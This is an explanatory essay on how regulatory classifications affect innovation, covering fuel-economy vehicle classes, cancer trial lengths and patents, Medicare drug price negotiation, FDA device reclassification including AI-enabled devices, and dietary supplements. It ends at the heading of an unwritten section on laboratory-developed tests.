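The light-truck category has lost most of its financial value to manufacturers in the past two years. They used to pay civil penalties for missing the fuel-economy standards, but Congress cut these to zero in the budget law of July 2025 (Roll Call, *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks*, 2026). In the model of stopping at a limit, this is like reducing the cost F to zero, so a manufacturer should no longer change a vehicle just to stay on the favourable side of the limit.

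At first manufacturers still had a reason to comply, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had its own limits on vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions, as S&P Global noted in December 2025. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed all of those limits in February. S&P Global had expected the agency's separate limits on other pollutants to remain.

The December 2025 proposal would have reclassified many crossovers as cars from model year 2028. Vehicles would no longer have qualified as trucks by having three rows of seats, and off-roaders would have had to meet all of four measurements instead of four out of five. Vehicles able to carry and tow heavy loads would also have qualified. S&P Global expected some versions of the Chevrolet Tahoe and Ford Expedition to remain trucks, but thought vehicles such as the Ford Explorer and Hyundai Palisade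 were less likely to qualify by towing.

Moving crossovers from the truck class to the car class can lower the average fuel economy of both. A manufacturer might sell equal numbers of cars at 40 miles per gallon, crossovers at 32 and pickups at 22. If the crossovers count as trucks, its cars average 40 and its trucks 26.1 (fuel-economy averages are calculated from fuel used per mile). Counting them as cars lowers the averages to 35.6 and 22, even though the vehicles haven't changed. Because reclassification would have made the standards much stricter under the old footprint curves, NHTSA proposed new curves along with the new definition.

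The administration signed the final rule on September 25, 2026. According to NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), it changes vehicle classification as well as the standards. Cuccio (2026) reports in *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule* that some vehicles will move from the truck class to the car class. S&P Global's predictions about particular models are based on the proposed criteria, which the agency could have changed in the final rule. The rule took effect on November 30, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Officially Retires Outdated Roof Crush Rule*. It lowers the expected fleet average for 2031 from 50.4 miles per gallon to about 34.9, which Roll Call describes as a modest increase from the 2024 new-vehicle average of about 30.1.

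Environmental groups are preparing to challenge the rule, and a future Congress could restore the penalties. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* reports that experts say the standards seem inconsequential without penalties. Manufacturers plan models years ahead, so they may keep designing for the boundary in case the penalties return.

The end of penalties could still provide new evidence about the rule's effect. If manufacturers had been adding features only to qualify vehicles as trucks, some of those features should disappear as models are redesigned. Sales will be a less reliable guide because other conditions have also changed. MPR News' *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) put the average price of gasoline at close to $4.50 a gallon in late September, which is high enough to push some buyers towards smaller cars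 however they are classified. Fuel prices give manufacturers much less reason to remove features such as fold-flat seats.

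## Comparing cancers: trial length and the choice of research projects

Fuel-economy rules set different standards for cars and light trucks, but drug regulation can favour some projects even when the legal standard is the same, because the evidence takes much longer to collect for some diseases. To sell a cancer drug in the United States, a company must show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective, and "effective" has usually meant that patients live longer. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) examined whether this requirement, together with the patent system, draws companies away from research on early-stage cancer and prevention.

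They compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One enrolled men with metastatic cancer, which had spread to other parts of the body. About 20% of such patients survive for five years. The researchers followed the men for a median of 12.8 months, found that the treatment added 3.9 months of life, and finished the trial in 3 years. The other trial enrolled men with localized cancer, which about 80% of patients survive for five years. Its median follow-up was 9.1 years, and the trial took 18 years.

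A trial detects an effect on survival by comparing deaths in two groups, so it has to continue until enough patients have died. Suppose that 1,000 patients join on the same day, that they die at a constant rate, and that the researchers need 200 deaths. They would wait about eight months if the cancer's five-year survival rate were 20%, and five years if it were 80%.

A company, Cougar Biotechnology, paid for the 3-year trial, while the National Cancer Institute (NCI), a US government agency, paid for the 18-year one. But the trials also differed in what they tested. The longer one tested radiotherapy combined with a short course of hormone treatment, and a company can't patent radiotherapy the way it can patent a new drug, so companies might have had little interest in that trial even if it had been short.

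### Private and social returns on a slow project

Commercialization lag is the time between an invention and its first sale. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before clinical trials begin, because a competitor might otherwise patent the drug first. Each year of trials therefore removes a year of protected sales. Companies may also be too impatient, for example because managers care more about this year's results than about profits in 15 years.

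The public also prefers to have a drug sooner. The argument of Budish and colleagues is that a longer lag reduces the company's return faster than it reduces the benefit to society. A simplified version of their model shows why. Let L be the lag in years, r the company's yearly discount rate and s society's. A profit of $1 a year from launch until the patent expires is worth

(e^(−rL) − e^(−20r)) / r

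at the time of invention, and a social benefit of $1 a year that never ends is worth e^(−sL) / s. With a discount rate of 10% for the company and 3% for society, the two prostate trials would give these values:

| | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 18 years | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's protected profit | $6.1 | $0.3 | 95% |
| Benefit to society | $30.5 | $19.4 | 36% |

The slower drug keeps almost two-thirds of its value to the public but only a twentieth of its value to the company. Patent expiry and the company's higher discount rate both contribute. If the company discounted at 3% too, its return would still fall by 91%, because the patent would still expire two years after launch. If the patent never expired but the company discounted at 10%, its return would fall by 78%.

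The regulator is therefore only partly responsible. If patents ran for 20 years from launch and companies were as patient as society, trials would be just as long, but private and social returns would both fall by 36%. This case also has no exempt category. Drugs for early and late cancer must meet the same standard, but they take different amounts of time to do so. Delay can deter a project even when the direct cost of approval, which matters more for medical devices, is the same.

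American law compensates for part of the delay. Since 1984, qualifying drugs have received an extra half-year of patent life for each year in clinical trials. The extension cannot exceed five years or carry protection past 14 years after approval. If trials take up the whole lag, the slower drug in the example gets seven protected years instead of two, which raises the company's return from $0.3 to $0.8. The faster drug gets no extension because it already has 17 years.

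### Cancer trials from 1973 to 2011

Nobody can observe the commercialization lag of a drug that no company developed, so Budish and colleagues used five-year survival as a substitute. They linked American patient records to an NCI registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011, which lists which patients were eligible for each trial. This gave them 201 patient groups, such as those with localized lung cancer.

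Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients with metastatic cancer and about 6,000 to patients with localized cancer. More than 17,000 accepted patients whose cancer had returned after treatment, and only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a 10-percentage-point higher five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

Market size does not explain the pattern. The relationship became slightly stronger when the researchers adjusted for the number of patients diagnosed, and hardly changed when they adjusted for the years of life lost to each cancer. It was also similar when they compared stages of the same cancer or used survival rates from 1973.

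However, the counts treat an 18-year trial the same as a 3-year trial that may have cost far less, so the gap in spending could be smaller than the gap in the number of trials. The adjustments also can't account for how difficult the science is. Early-stage cancers might attract fewer trials because researchers have fewer promising ideas for treating them with drugs.

### Blood cancers and surrogate endpoints

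To test that explanation, Budish and colleagues looked for cancers in which patients may live for years but trials can still be short. Such trials can use a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour size that is accepted in place of survival. In leukaemias and lymphomas, blood cell counts and bone marrow tests show whether the disease is in remission after treatment, and the FDA has long accepted remission as evidence. In a sample of 39 approvals, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53% of those for other cancers.

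Among blood cancers, those with higher survival rates had, if anything, more trials. This suggests that a lack of scientific opportunities does not explain why more survivable cancers generally attract less research. Blood cancers also do not seem to be easier to study in general, because the deadliest ones, for which a surrogate saves little time, had about as many trials as the deadliest other cancers. The researchers estimate from this comparison that shortening the lag by one year would increase research investment by 7% to 23%.

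This is good evidence against a general difference in scientific difficulty, but surgery could also explain the pattern. Surgeons can often remove a localized tumour in the breast or colon, which leaves less for a drug to do, but they can't remove a leukaemia. Companies might therefore neglect survivable cancers when they are solid tumours but not when they are blood cancers, even if all trials took the same time. The similarity among the deadliest cancers doesn't rule this out, because surgery seldom cures a cancer that has spread.

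The test also does not show where the additional blood cancer research came from. Companies may have moved scientists from other cancers, which would be redirection, or hired more scientists.

### Public trials and prevention drugs

Society also gains from speed, so more research on faster projects is not necessarily a mistake. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private funders with public ones, which do not depend on patents. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly financed trials and about 13% fewer privately financed ones. Public bodies financed essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor.

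Scarce scientific opportunities should discourage both public and private funders, so the steeper fall in private trials suggests that companies' incentives matter. The size of the difference is less informative, because the registry lacks a sponsor for about half the trials and public agencies may deliberately choose work that companies neglect. Companies also avoid research whose results they cannot sell, even if it would finish quickly. Budish and colleagues give the example of a trial showing that a pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No company would finance it, because anyone could follow the pattern for free. If public trials in early cancer more often test surgery, radiotherapy or old drugs, some of the difference is not due to delay.

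At the time of the study, the FDA had approved only six drugs to prevent cancer, counting the cervical cancer vaccines as one. The approvals of diclofenac, celecoxib, Photofrin and the vaccines used surrogates. The vaccine trials, for example, measured infection with the virus that causes cervical cancer. The other two drugs, BCG and tamoxifen, relied mainly on public money. BCG was approved for an early form of bladder cancer. Tamoxifen was already sold as a breast cancer treatment when a publicly funded trial showed that it could prevent the disease in women at high risk.

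So no company had brought a prevention drug to market by paying for a trial long enough to see who developed cancer. This fits the model well, but we can't tell from six successes how many other prevention drugs were scientifically possible. Prevention also means giving drugs to healthy people, who have less reason to accept side effects.

### How the estimate of 890,000 life-years works

Between 1973 and 2003, five-year survival improved for both the deadlier and the more survivable blood cancers. Among other cancers, it improved mainly for those with low survival at the start. Budish and colleagues used this contrast to estimate how much survival might have improved with shorter lags.

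They first measured how survival in 2003 depended on survival in 1973 among blood cancers. They then applied that relationship to every other cancer and stage, as if those had also had short lags. The predicted survival rates averaged 13.2 percentage points above the actual ones. In their data, going from 0% to 100% five-year survival corresponded to 8.1 more years of life, so 13.2 points correspond to 1.07 years per patient. They multiplied each group's gain by the number of Americans diagnosed in 2003 and added the results to get about 890,000 life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, this is $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

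The figure is an estimate of the benefit of shorter lags, which is larger than the harm from patents and impatience because even a perfectly patient society would gain from finishing trials sooner. It also depends on the assumptions that solid tumours would have responded to more research as blood cancers did, and that they had equally reliable surrogate endpoints.

Earlier diagnosis is a smaller problem. Screening can raise five-year survival without prolonging anyone's life, because the five years start at an earlier diagnosis. But screening grew mostly for solid tumours such as breast and prostate cancer, so it would have made survival gains in solid tumours look larger and the estimated loss smaller.

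### Later evidence on surrogates and patents

A surrogate that fails to predict survival could attract research without helping patients. For example, men with more extensive prostate cancer tend to have more of a protein called PSA in their blood, but PSA does not make the cancer progress, so a drug that lowers it may not lengthen life. The FDA has accepted this risk for serious diseases since 1992, when it began its accelerated approval programme. A company can sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

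The FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth, a surrogate for survival, but revoked the approval in 2011 after further trials found no gain in survival. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 uses of cancer drugs approved this way from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them. Some of the others may still help patients, since a few trials were unfinished. But the record makes it doubtful that surrogates would have helped patients with solid tumours as much as the 890,000 estimate assumes.

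Heart disease is a more encouraging precedent. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors. Companies later used these measures as surrogates to win approval for most of the drugs that prevent heart disease. A company that proved a surrogate reliable would also help its competitors, which is a reason for governments to pay for such research.

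Later evidence also supports the patent half of the argument. *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs* (Gaessler and Wagner, 2022) studies drugs whose patents were struck down during development and finds that those that lost expected years of exclusive sales were less likely to reach the market. Losing a patent changes neither the molecule nor the trials it needs, so this is a cleaner test of exclusivity than a comparison between cancers. The study does not test whether companies then choose projects with shorter trials.

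Budish and colleagues suggest counting protection from the date of approval, or subsidizing research with long lags. The first remedy could have drawbacks. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), a summary of the study, mentions the concern that stronger patents can hold back later research.

### Price negotiation for pills and biologics

Since 2022, American drug companies have also faced a rule that explicitly separates two kinds of drug. The Inflation Reduction Act lets Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, negotiate the prices of some of the drugs on which it spends the most. According to *Impact of Medicare Price Negotiation Program on Clinical Trials*, an analysis by the consultancy Charles River Associates, the lower negotiated price can apply from nine years after approval for small-molecule drugs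 and from 13 years for biologics. Small-molecule drugs are made by chemical synthesis and are often pills. Biologics are larger molecules, usually made in living cells and given by injection or infusion.

Critics call the four-year difference the "pill penalty". Biologics already had another advantage. A 2010 law gave qualifying biologics 12 years of exclusivity from approval, while new small-molecule drugs get five.

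The rule may also make research on early-stage cancer less attractive. Companies often win approval for a cancer drug in late-stage patients first, then test it at earlier stages, but the negotiation clock starts at the first approval. If the second trial ends eight years after that approval, a pill chosen for negotiation may have one year left before the lower price applies, while a biologic would have five.

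Some early studies report a fall in this kind of research. Becaris Publishing describes one, co-written by Hanke Zheng, in which industry-funded trials of drugs already on the market declined after the law, while government-sponsored trials did not. The comparison helps rule out causes that would affect all medical research, but it does less to rule out a shortage of capital, which would hurt companies more than government agencies.

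Investment figures have the same weakness. The consultancy Vital Transformation found that investment in small-molecule drugs by companies worth less than $2 billion had fallen by 68% since the law's introduction, according to the Business Wire press release *New Research Reveals the Devastating Impact*. ITIF, a think tank that wants the rule changed, dates the decline from September 2021, when Congress was still debating earlier proposals. Biotechnology share prices were already falling by then, and interest rates rose sharply the following year. A study could attribute the decline to the pill rule only if it showed that, among similar companies, investment in pills fell relative to investment in biologics.

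The campaign group Patients For Affordable Drugs Now (2025) replies that investment in drug research has reached record levels since the law passed. That counts against a general collapse, but total investment could reach a record even while shifting from pills to biologics. The list of negotiated drugs is also inconclusive. Small molecules made up 70% of the first group, as Charles River Associates report, partly because the early rounds left out drugs covered by Part B, the section of Medicare that pays for most treatments given in clinics. Part B drugs were first included in the round whose prices were announced in November 2026, according to *CMS Sets Negotiated Prices for 13 More Medicare Drugs for 2028* (McCrear, 2026).

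The evidence so far is therefore stronger for a decline in some pill research than for a shift to biologics. If companies do switch, patients with brain diseases could lose the most, because small molecules can cross from the blood into the brain more easily than most biologics.

The statute's nine- and 13-year periods remain in force. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, issued a permanent regulation for the negotiation programme on November 5, 2026, effective December 5. The Priority Review's *CMS finalizes Medicare drug price negotiation rule for prices effective in 2029* (2026) lists no change to either period among the regulation's policies. The EPIC Act, a bill introduced in February 2025, would give pills 13 years as well.

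Congress has already widened a different exemption. The original law exempted drugs for a single rare disease, so a company could lose the exemption by developing its drug for a second one. An amendment of July 2025 extends the exemption to drugs for more than one rare disease, starting with the 2028 prices (Jones Day, *Congress Expands Orphan Drug Exemptions From Medicare Price Negotiations*, 2025).

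The new regulation also closes a loophole that was close to relabelling. A company whose biologic is given by infusion can add hyaluronidase, an enzyme that allows injection under the skin. If Medicare counted the combination as a separate drug, the company could move patients to it and avoid the negotiated price. The Priority Review reports that CMS will now treat the two versions as one drug when the enzyme creates a new formulation and allows a new route of administration. Patients may still prefer the injection, which is usually much quicker than an infusion.

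## Medical devices before and after reclassification

Medical devices allow a more direct test of the rules' effect than a comparison between cancers, because the FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a category with lighter regulation. Researchers can then compare what inventors did before and after the move.

### Device classes and predicates

Since 1976, American law has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products, such as tongue depressors, and most products in the class need no FDA review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk products, which usually reach the market through a route called the 510(k). Class III covers the highest-risk products, which generally need premarket approval, with clinical evidence. It is also the default for a device unlike anything already on sale. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) reports that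 about 41% of the FDA's product codes are in Class I, 56% in Class II and 2% in Class III.

A company on the 510(k) route must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the comparison covers intended use, technology and performance testing. A company that cannot show equivalence must seek premarket approval or, if its device is novel but not high-risk, ask the FDA to create a new category for it.

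In a 2010 survey by Josh Makower and colleagues, which Rogers cites, companies reported average FDA-related costs of $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for a 510(k). The difference, about $51 million, is a rough estimate of F in the model of stopping at a limit. Most of the 204 companies were at an early stage, and a firm learning the process probably spends more than a large manufacturer that has been through it many times. The products also differed, so $51 million is not what any one company would save by changing routes.

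UpDoc, an app that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on taking insulin, shows how a predicate can help a device get cleared. Its maker applied on September 29, 2025 and received clearance 85 days later, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). The predicate was an earlier insulin product, the d-Nav System. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the two products' intended use, users and settings as the same, and lists different brands and types of insulin as the main difference. UpDoc's maker supplied software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, and the summary lists "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable".

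UpDoc's legal category is "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which was meant for devices that calculate how well a person's lungs should perform. Another insulin product in this category, the iSage Rx Platform, used an earlier iSage product as its predicate, according to the FDA's *510(k) Summary* (2024). Each cleared device can then become a predicate itself. The FDA's standard clearance letter refers to devices on sale before May 28, 1976, or to devices that the agency has since reclassified. A product can therefore be far removed from the first device in its chain of predicates without any device in that chain having gone through premarket approval.

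Stern (2017), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company with a new kind of high-risk device waited about 34% longer for approval, or 7.2 months, than the companies that followed it. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank when the FDA published guidelines on the evidence it wanted. Small firms were less likely to go first. Paul Citron argued in *Medical Devices* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2011) that the burden of approval leads companies to drop major inventions and improve existing products instead, because a supplement to an old approval is much quicker. That would be redirection, but Citron's main evidence is a low number of applications for breakthrough devices, which could have other causes.

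The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, made the opposite criticism of the 510(k) in 2011. It concluded that the route was not enough to assure safety, partly because nobody had systematically assessed the pre-1976 devices on which the chains depend. Faults may also pass down a chain. Kadakia and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious kind of recall were several times more likely to undergo one themselves. Part of this pattern would occur without inherited faults, though, because some kinds of device are more dangerous than others.

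### How Rogers measured the effect of reclassification

Rogers collected every reclassification from 1980 to 2015. The main analysis covers 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion devices. It also covers a larger group that moved from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing.

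The main analysis excludes reclassifications that companies petitioned for. In those cases, patent filings jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run increase was more than twice as large. Companies may have petitioned because they already had something to sell, so including these cases would exaggerate the effect of reclassification. When the FDA acted on its own, inventors could hardly predict the date. The agency took about a decade to reclassify soft contact lenses because the evidence it needed was in manufacturers' confidential applications.

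The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change among reclassified devices with the change among devices that stayed in their class. Suppose patents for daily-wear lenses rise from 8 a year to 25, while patents for extended-wear lenses, which remain in Class III, rise from 8 to 12. The estimated effect is 17 − 4 = 13 patents a year. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influences both kinds of lens equally, such as a better plastic. The estimate is wrong if patenting for the two groups would have diverged without reclassification, so Rogers checked the ten years before each reclassification and found no sign of divergence.

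Because the moves happened in different years, Rogers built a separate data set for each, with its own comparison devices, and analyzed them together. This "stacked" design avoids treating a device that has already moved as one that has not.

Rogers repeated the analysis with three comparison groups because no single group is ideal. The preferred group matches each reclassified device type to the two never-reclassified types with the most similar record over the previous five years. The second consists of devices for similar ailments with similar risks, which face the same changes in medical practice. The third consists of devices that the FDA reclassified after the study period, when it judged that they too were suitable for lighter rules.

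### More patents, more products and new firms

These are the main estimates against matched devices, per device type per year:

| Move | Outcome | Average before | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III to II | Patent filings | 8.25 | +11.6 | Yes |
| III to II | New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | Yes |
| III to II | First-time firms submitting devices | 0.07 | +0.42 | Yes |
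| III to II | Reported hospitalizations | 0.25 | +3.0 | Yes |
| II to I | Patent filings | 16.5 | +10.4 | No |
| II to I | First-time firms filing patents | 7.45 | +5.4 | Yes |
| II to I | Reported hospitalizations | 0.14 | −1.8 | Yes |

Moving from Class III to Class II therefore raised patent filings by about 140% and submissions by about 315%. The percentages are large partly because the starting figures are small; a 600% rise in first-time firms means one arrived every two years instead of every 14. The later patents also received more citations, which suggests that companies were not just filing more trivial ones. When Rogers used a language model to remove patents that did not describe a device, the estimated increase fell by about a third. That third seems to be in complementary technologies, such as drugs that doctors use with the device.

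Submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, while patents rose gradually over several years. Some of the early submissions were probably for products that existed before the change, either finished devices that had not been worth the cost of premarket approval or devices that companies had already launched in Europe. The slow rise in patents is therefore better evidence that companies began new research.

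Firms with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Rogers also checked whether the apparent newcomers were subsidiaries of established companies, and found that only one of 20 new spinal-implant manufacturers was a subsidiary.

The move from Class II to Class I had weaker effects on invention. The number of first-time firms filing patents rose by 72%, but when Rogers compares the devices with matched ones, the rise in patents overall could be due to chance. Rogers reports that the price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%, but that figure is a change in logarithms, equivalent to a fall of about 27%. The estimate covers 15 device types, which a language model linked to procedures in insurance claims. When professional medical coders made the links instead, the estimated fall was about 13%.

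### Where the additional effort came from

Rogers finds no statistically significant change in patents for similar devices after either kind of move, though they should have fallen if companies had taken engineers from those devices. Rogers suggests this is because inventors specialize. Many are practising doctors who improve the instruments they use themselves, so a lighter rule for one device gives them little reason to stop work on another. This points to new effort more than to redirection from similar devices.

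The test is not very precise, though. After moves from Class III to Class II, closely related types lost an estimated 2.4 patents a year relative to the devices Rogers compared them with. The standard error is 1.6, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5.5 to a gain of 0.7. The related types had averaged only 0.4 patents a year beforehand, so there was little effort to lose, and the estimate must reflect slower growth than in the comparison devices.

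The effort could also have come from work on products too different for Rogers to count as neighbours. Companies that had already submitted other devices entered the reclassified types about 1.4 times more per year, up from 0.28, and some of their engineers presumably had other work before. This explanation fits newly founded firms less well, although their founders and investors had alternatives too.

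### Safety after reclassification

Rogers finds no consistent change in serious adverse events after devices moved from Class III to Class II. Reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year relative to all three comparison groups, but the rise is statistically significant only relative to matched devices. It may reflect greater use of the devices, but Rogers could link only 3 of the 12 device types to insurance claims, too few to adjust for use.

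After devices moved from Class II to Class I, reports of hospitalizations, life-threatening events and deaths all declined relative to the comparison devices. Reports were rising generally, and they rose less for the devices that moved. This is why the relative decline in hospitalizations, 1.8 a year, can be larger than the starting average of 0.14.

One reason for the general rise is that manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database only in 1996, the year of the first large group of reclassifications. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* raised this problem with an earlier draft. When a database records few events before a change, similar trends in that period are weak evidence of what would have happened without the change. Rogers replies that serious reports from hospitals and other sources also fell, although the 1996 database change did not affect them. Recalls give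 some further support. From about seven years after reclassification, reclassified devices had roughly half as many as matched ones. Safer designs may have taken that long to arrive, but the delay also leaves time for other causes.

Rogers argues that less review might make devices safer by increasing companies' legal liability. Courts had often treated FDA clearance of a Class II device as a defence against injury claims. A company whose device moved to Class I lost this defence, so a dangerous product could cost it more. Safety improved most among large firms, as expected if liability was the cause, since small firms can escape the largest claims through bankruptcy. When more than 200 other device types moved to Class I in 2015, most of their makers had already lost the defence, and the devices' safety record did not change.

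The legal timing complicates the argument because a 1996 Supreme Court decision had already weakened the defence for Class II devices. Makers of devices that moved in 1998 therefore had less protection left to lose.

The effect of reclassification also seems to depend on the age of the technology. Testing before sale can catch unanticipated problems while engineers are still discovering how a device fails, but it adds less once standards cover the known failures. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II stops increasing the share of reports that are serious once the type has been in use for about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the estimate is 63 years. Over 80% of current Class III types are more than 30 years old. But the 30-year estimate comes from a line fitted to only 25 device types, and the 63-year estimate comes from a slope barely distinguishable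 from zero.

A device is not similar to the ones in the study just because it is old. Fiedler doubts that the results apply to Class III in general, because the FDA chose devices that were unusual for the class. None of the 12 was life-sustaining. Rogers accepts that the estimates describe lower-risk devices and improvements to established technologies, not new kinds of device. The estimates are therefore not a test of Citron's claim about major inventions.

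Fiedler also questioned whether the draft's estimate of benefits accounted for research costs and losses in the value of existing patents. But he accepted that classification decisions can have large effects on patents and market entry.

### AI-enabled devices

The FDA's public list of authorized devices that use AI had 1,614 entries as of its September 4, 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorized by the end of 2025, or 96%, used the 510(k) route. The agency's radiology panel reviewed 76.5%, and its psychiatry panel reviewed none.

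Many of the radiology products do one narrow job. The FDA has separate categories for software that flags urgent scans, software that finds suspicious spots and software that assesses a spot the radiologist has already found. A company with one cleared tool generally needs a new 510(k) to add another.

The radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned to change this. Its proposal would have let a manufacturer with one clearance add further tools under the same regulation without a new application, provided it monitored them after launch (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2025). The company argued that American rules keep AI products from doing as much as those sold in Europe and Asia. RSNA, a radiologists' society, objected that the exemption would admit entirely new products without review.

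The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption for radiology AI in April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that a company's success with one device does not show that it can develop the next one properly. Over several years, the FDA had put every application in one product category on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the applicants already had a similar product on the market.

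If Harrison.ai is right, the rules redirect developers from broad tools to narrow ones. The 510(k) route could also favour radiology over other fields, because developers there have hundreds of possible predicates. But *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) links radiology's lead to how well deep learning works on images. Narrow tools are also easier to build and test under any rules. The counts don't show how much each cause contributes, because they include no comparable developers who faced different rules.

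They also show little about whether the products help patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials and found studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions for three.

The FDA has cleared at least one device that contains a generative model, UpDoc's insulin app. In June 2026 the company announced that the app used large language models to communicate with patients and described it as the first such device, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had written that the agency did not appear to have authorized any generative device. The omission is understandable, because the FDA's decision summary for UpDoc does not mention a language model.

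Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose within a plan set by the patient's doctor. The clearance lets the company make certain later changes without a new application, provided the changes don't alter the dosing logic. Keeping the model out of dosing probably made it easier to show that UpDoc was equivalent to d-Nav, though the company could have chosen the same design for safety alone.

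Some generative models with a larger role in diagnosis have received breakthrough designation, which offers closer contact with the FDA and faster review but not permission to sell. One is a chest X-ray model from Cognita (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its software that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

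In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative devices. One proposal, which borrows from the training of doctors, would require benchmark tests of a model first and then confirmation of its performance in clinical use. The first report-drafting model authorized could become the predicate for later ones.

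## Market histories of exempt health products

Dietary supplements, tests that laboratories develop for their own use, and drugs that pharmacies mix to order have each spent decades almost entirely outside premarket approval, and each has become a large industry. Their histories are good evidence of what companies sold under an exemption. They are weaker evidence of what the same companies would have done without it, because they offer no comparison as clean as the one between reclassified devices and those that stayed in their class.

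### Dietary supplements

Before 1994 the FDA mostly regulated supplements as foods. According to FindLaw's *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act Summary*, it evaluated the safety of new ingredients under a 1958 law on food additives. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 ended most of that review for products taken by mouth that contain vitamins, minerals, herbs, amino acids or similar ingredients. Companies need no approval to sell these products, and the FDA's *Information for Consumers on Using Dietary Supplements* explains that they can often start selling without telling the agency. If a product contains an ingredient new to the American market since 1994, they must generally send the FDA their safety evidence 75 days before selling it. To remove a product on safety grounds, the FDA has to prove that it is unsafe.

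Whether a product is a supplement or a drug depends largely on the claims made for it. A product labelled as lowering cholesterol is legally a drug, because that is a disease claim. Helping to maintain cholesterol that is already normal is a "structure or function" claim, which describes an effect on the normal body. A label with this kind of claim must add that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product is not meant to treat or prevent any disease. Relabelling is easy because the same capsule could carry either claim.

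About 600 American manufacturers sold about 4,000 supplements in 1994, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Dietary Supplements* (2005). The FDA's estimate had passed 29,000 by about 2000, and Scripps News' *How are dietary supplements regulated?* gives a more recent figure of over 95,000. At the 2005 report's figure of about 1,000 new products a year, the total would have reached only about 10,000 by 2000, so these counts probably do not measure the same thing. An exact count is impossible because companies can sell supplements without notifying the FDA.

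The market grew a great deal, but the Act was not the only cause. RAPS's *Dietary supplements and public safety*, a defence of the Act, argues that popular demand and grassroots lobbying helped the industry as much as the law did. If growing demand led to both the law and the rise in sales, comparing the market before and after 1994 exaggerates the law's effect.

Some supplements have clear benefits. Folic acid, for example, prevents many serious defects of the brain and spine when taken before conception and in early pregnancy. Others contain drugs not listed on the label. In a 2018 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Tucker and colleagues counted 776 adulterated supplements in FDA warnings from 2007 to 2016, mostly sold for sexual enhancement, weight loss or muscle building. Common hidden ingredients included sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, and sibutramine, a weight-loss drug that left the American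 market in 2010 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The exemption does not permit such products, but it makes them easier to sell because nobody examines them before they go on sale. The count cannot be used to estimate what share of all supplements contain hidden drugs, since the FDA tests mainly the kinds it already suspects.

Geller and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 that supplements cause about 23,000 emergency hospital visits a year, about 2,150 of which lead to admission. Among young adults, weight-loss and energy products were common causes. Among people aged 65 and over, more than a third of the visits were for choking or trouble swallowing a pill, which a review of the ingredients would not have prevented. The burden of proof also slows the FDA. The agency proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant, in 1997 but did not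 ban it from supplements until 2004, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

### Laboratory-developed tests

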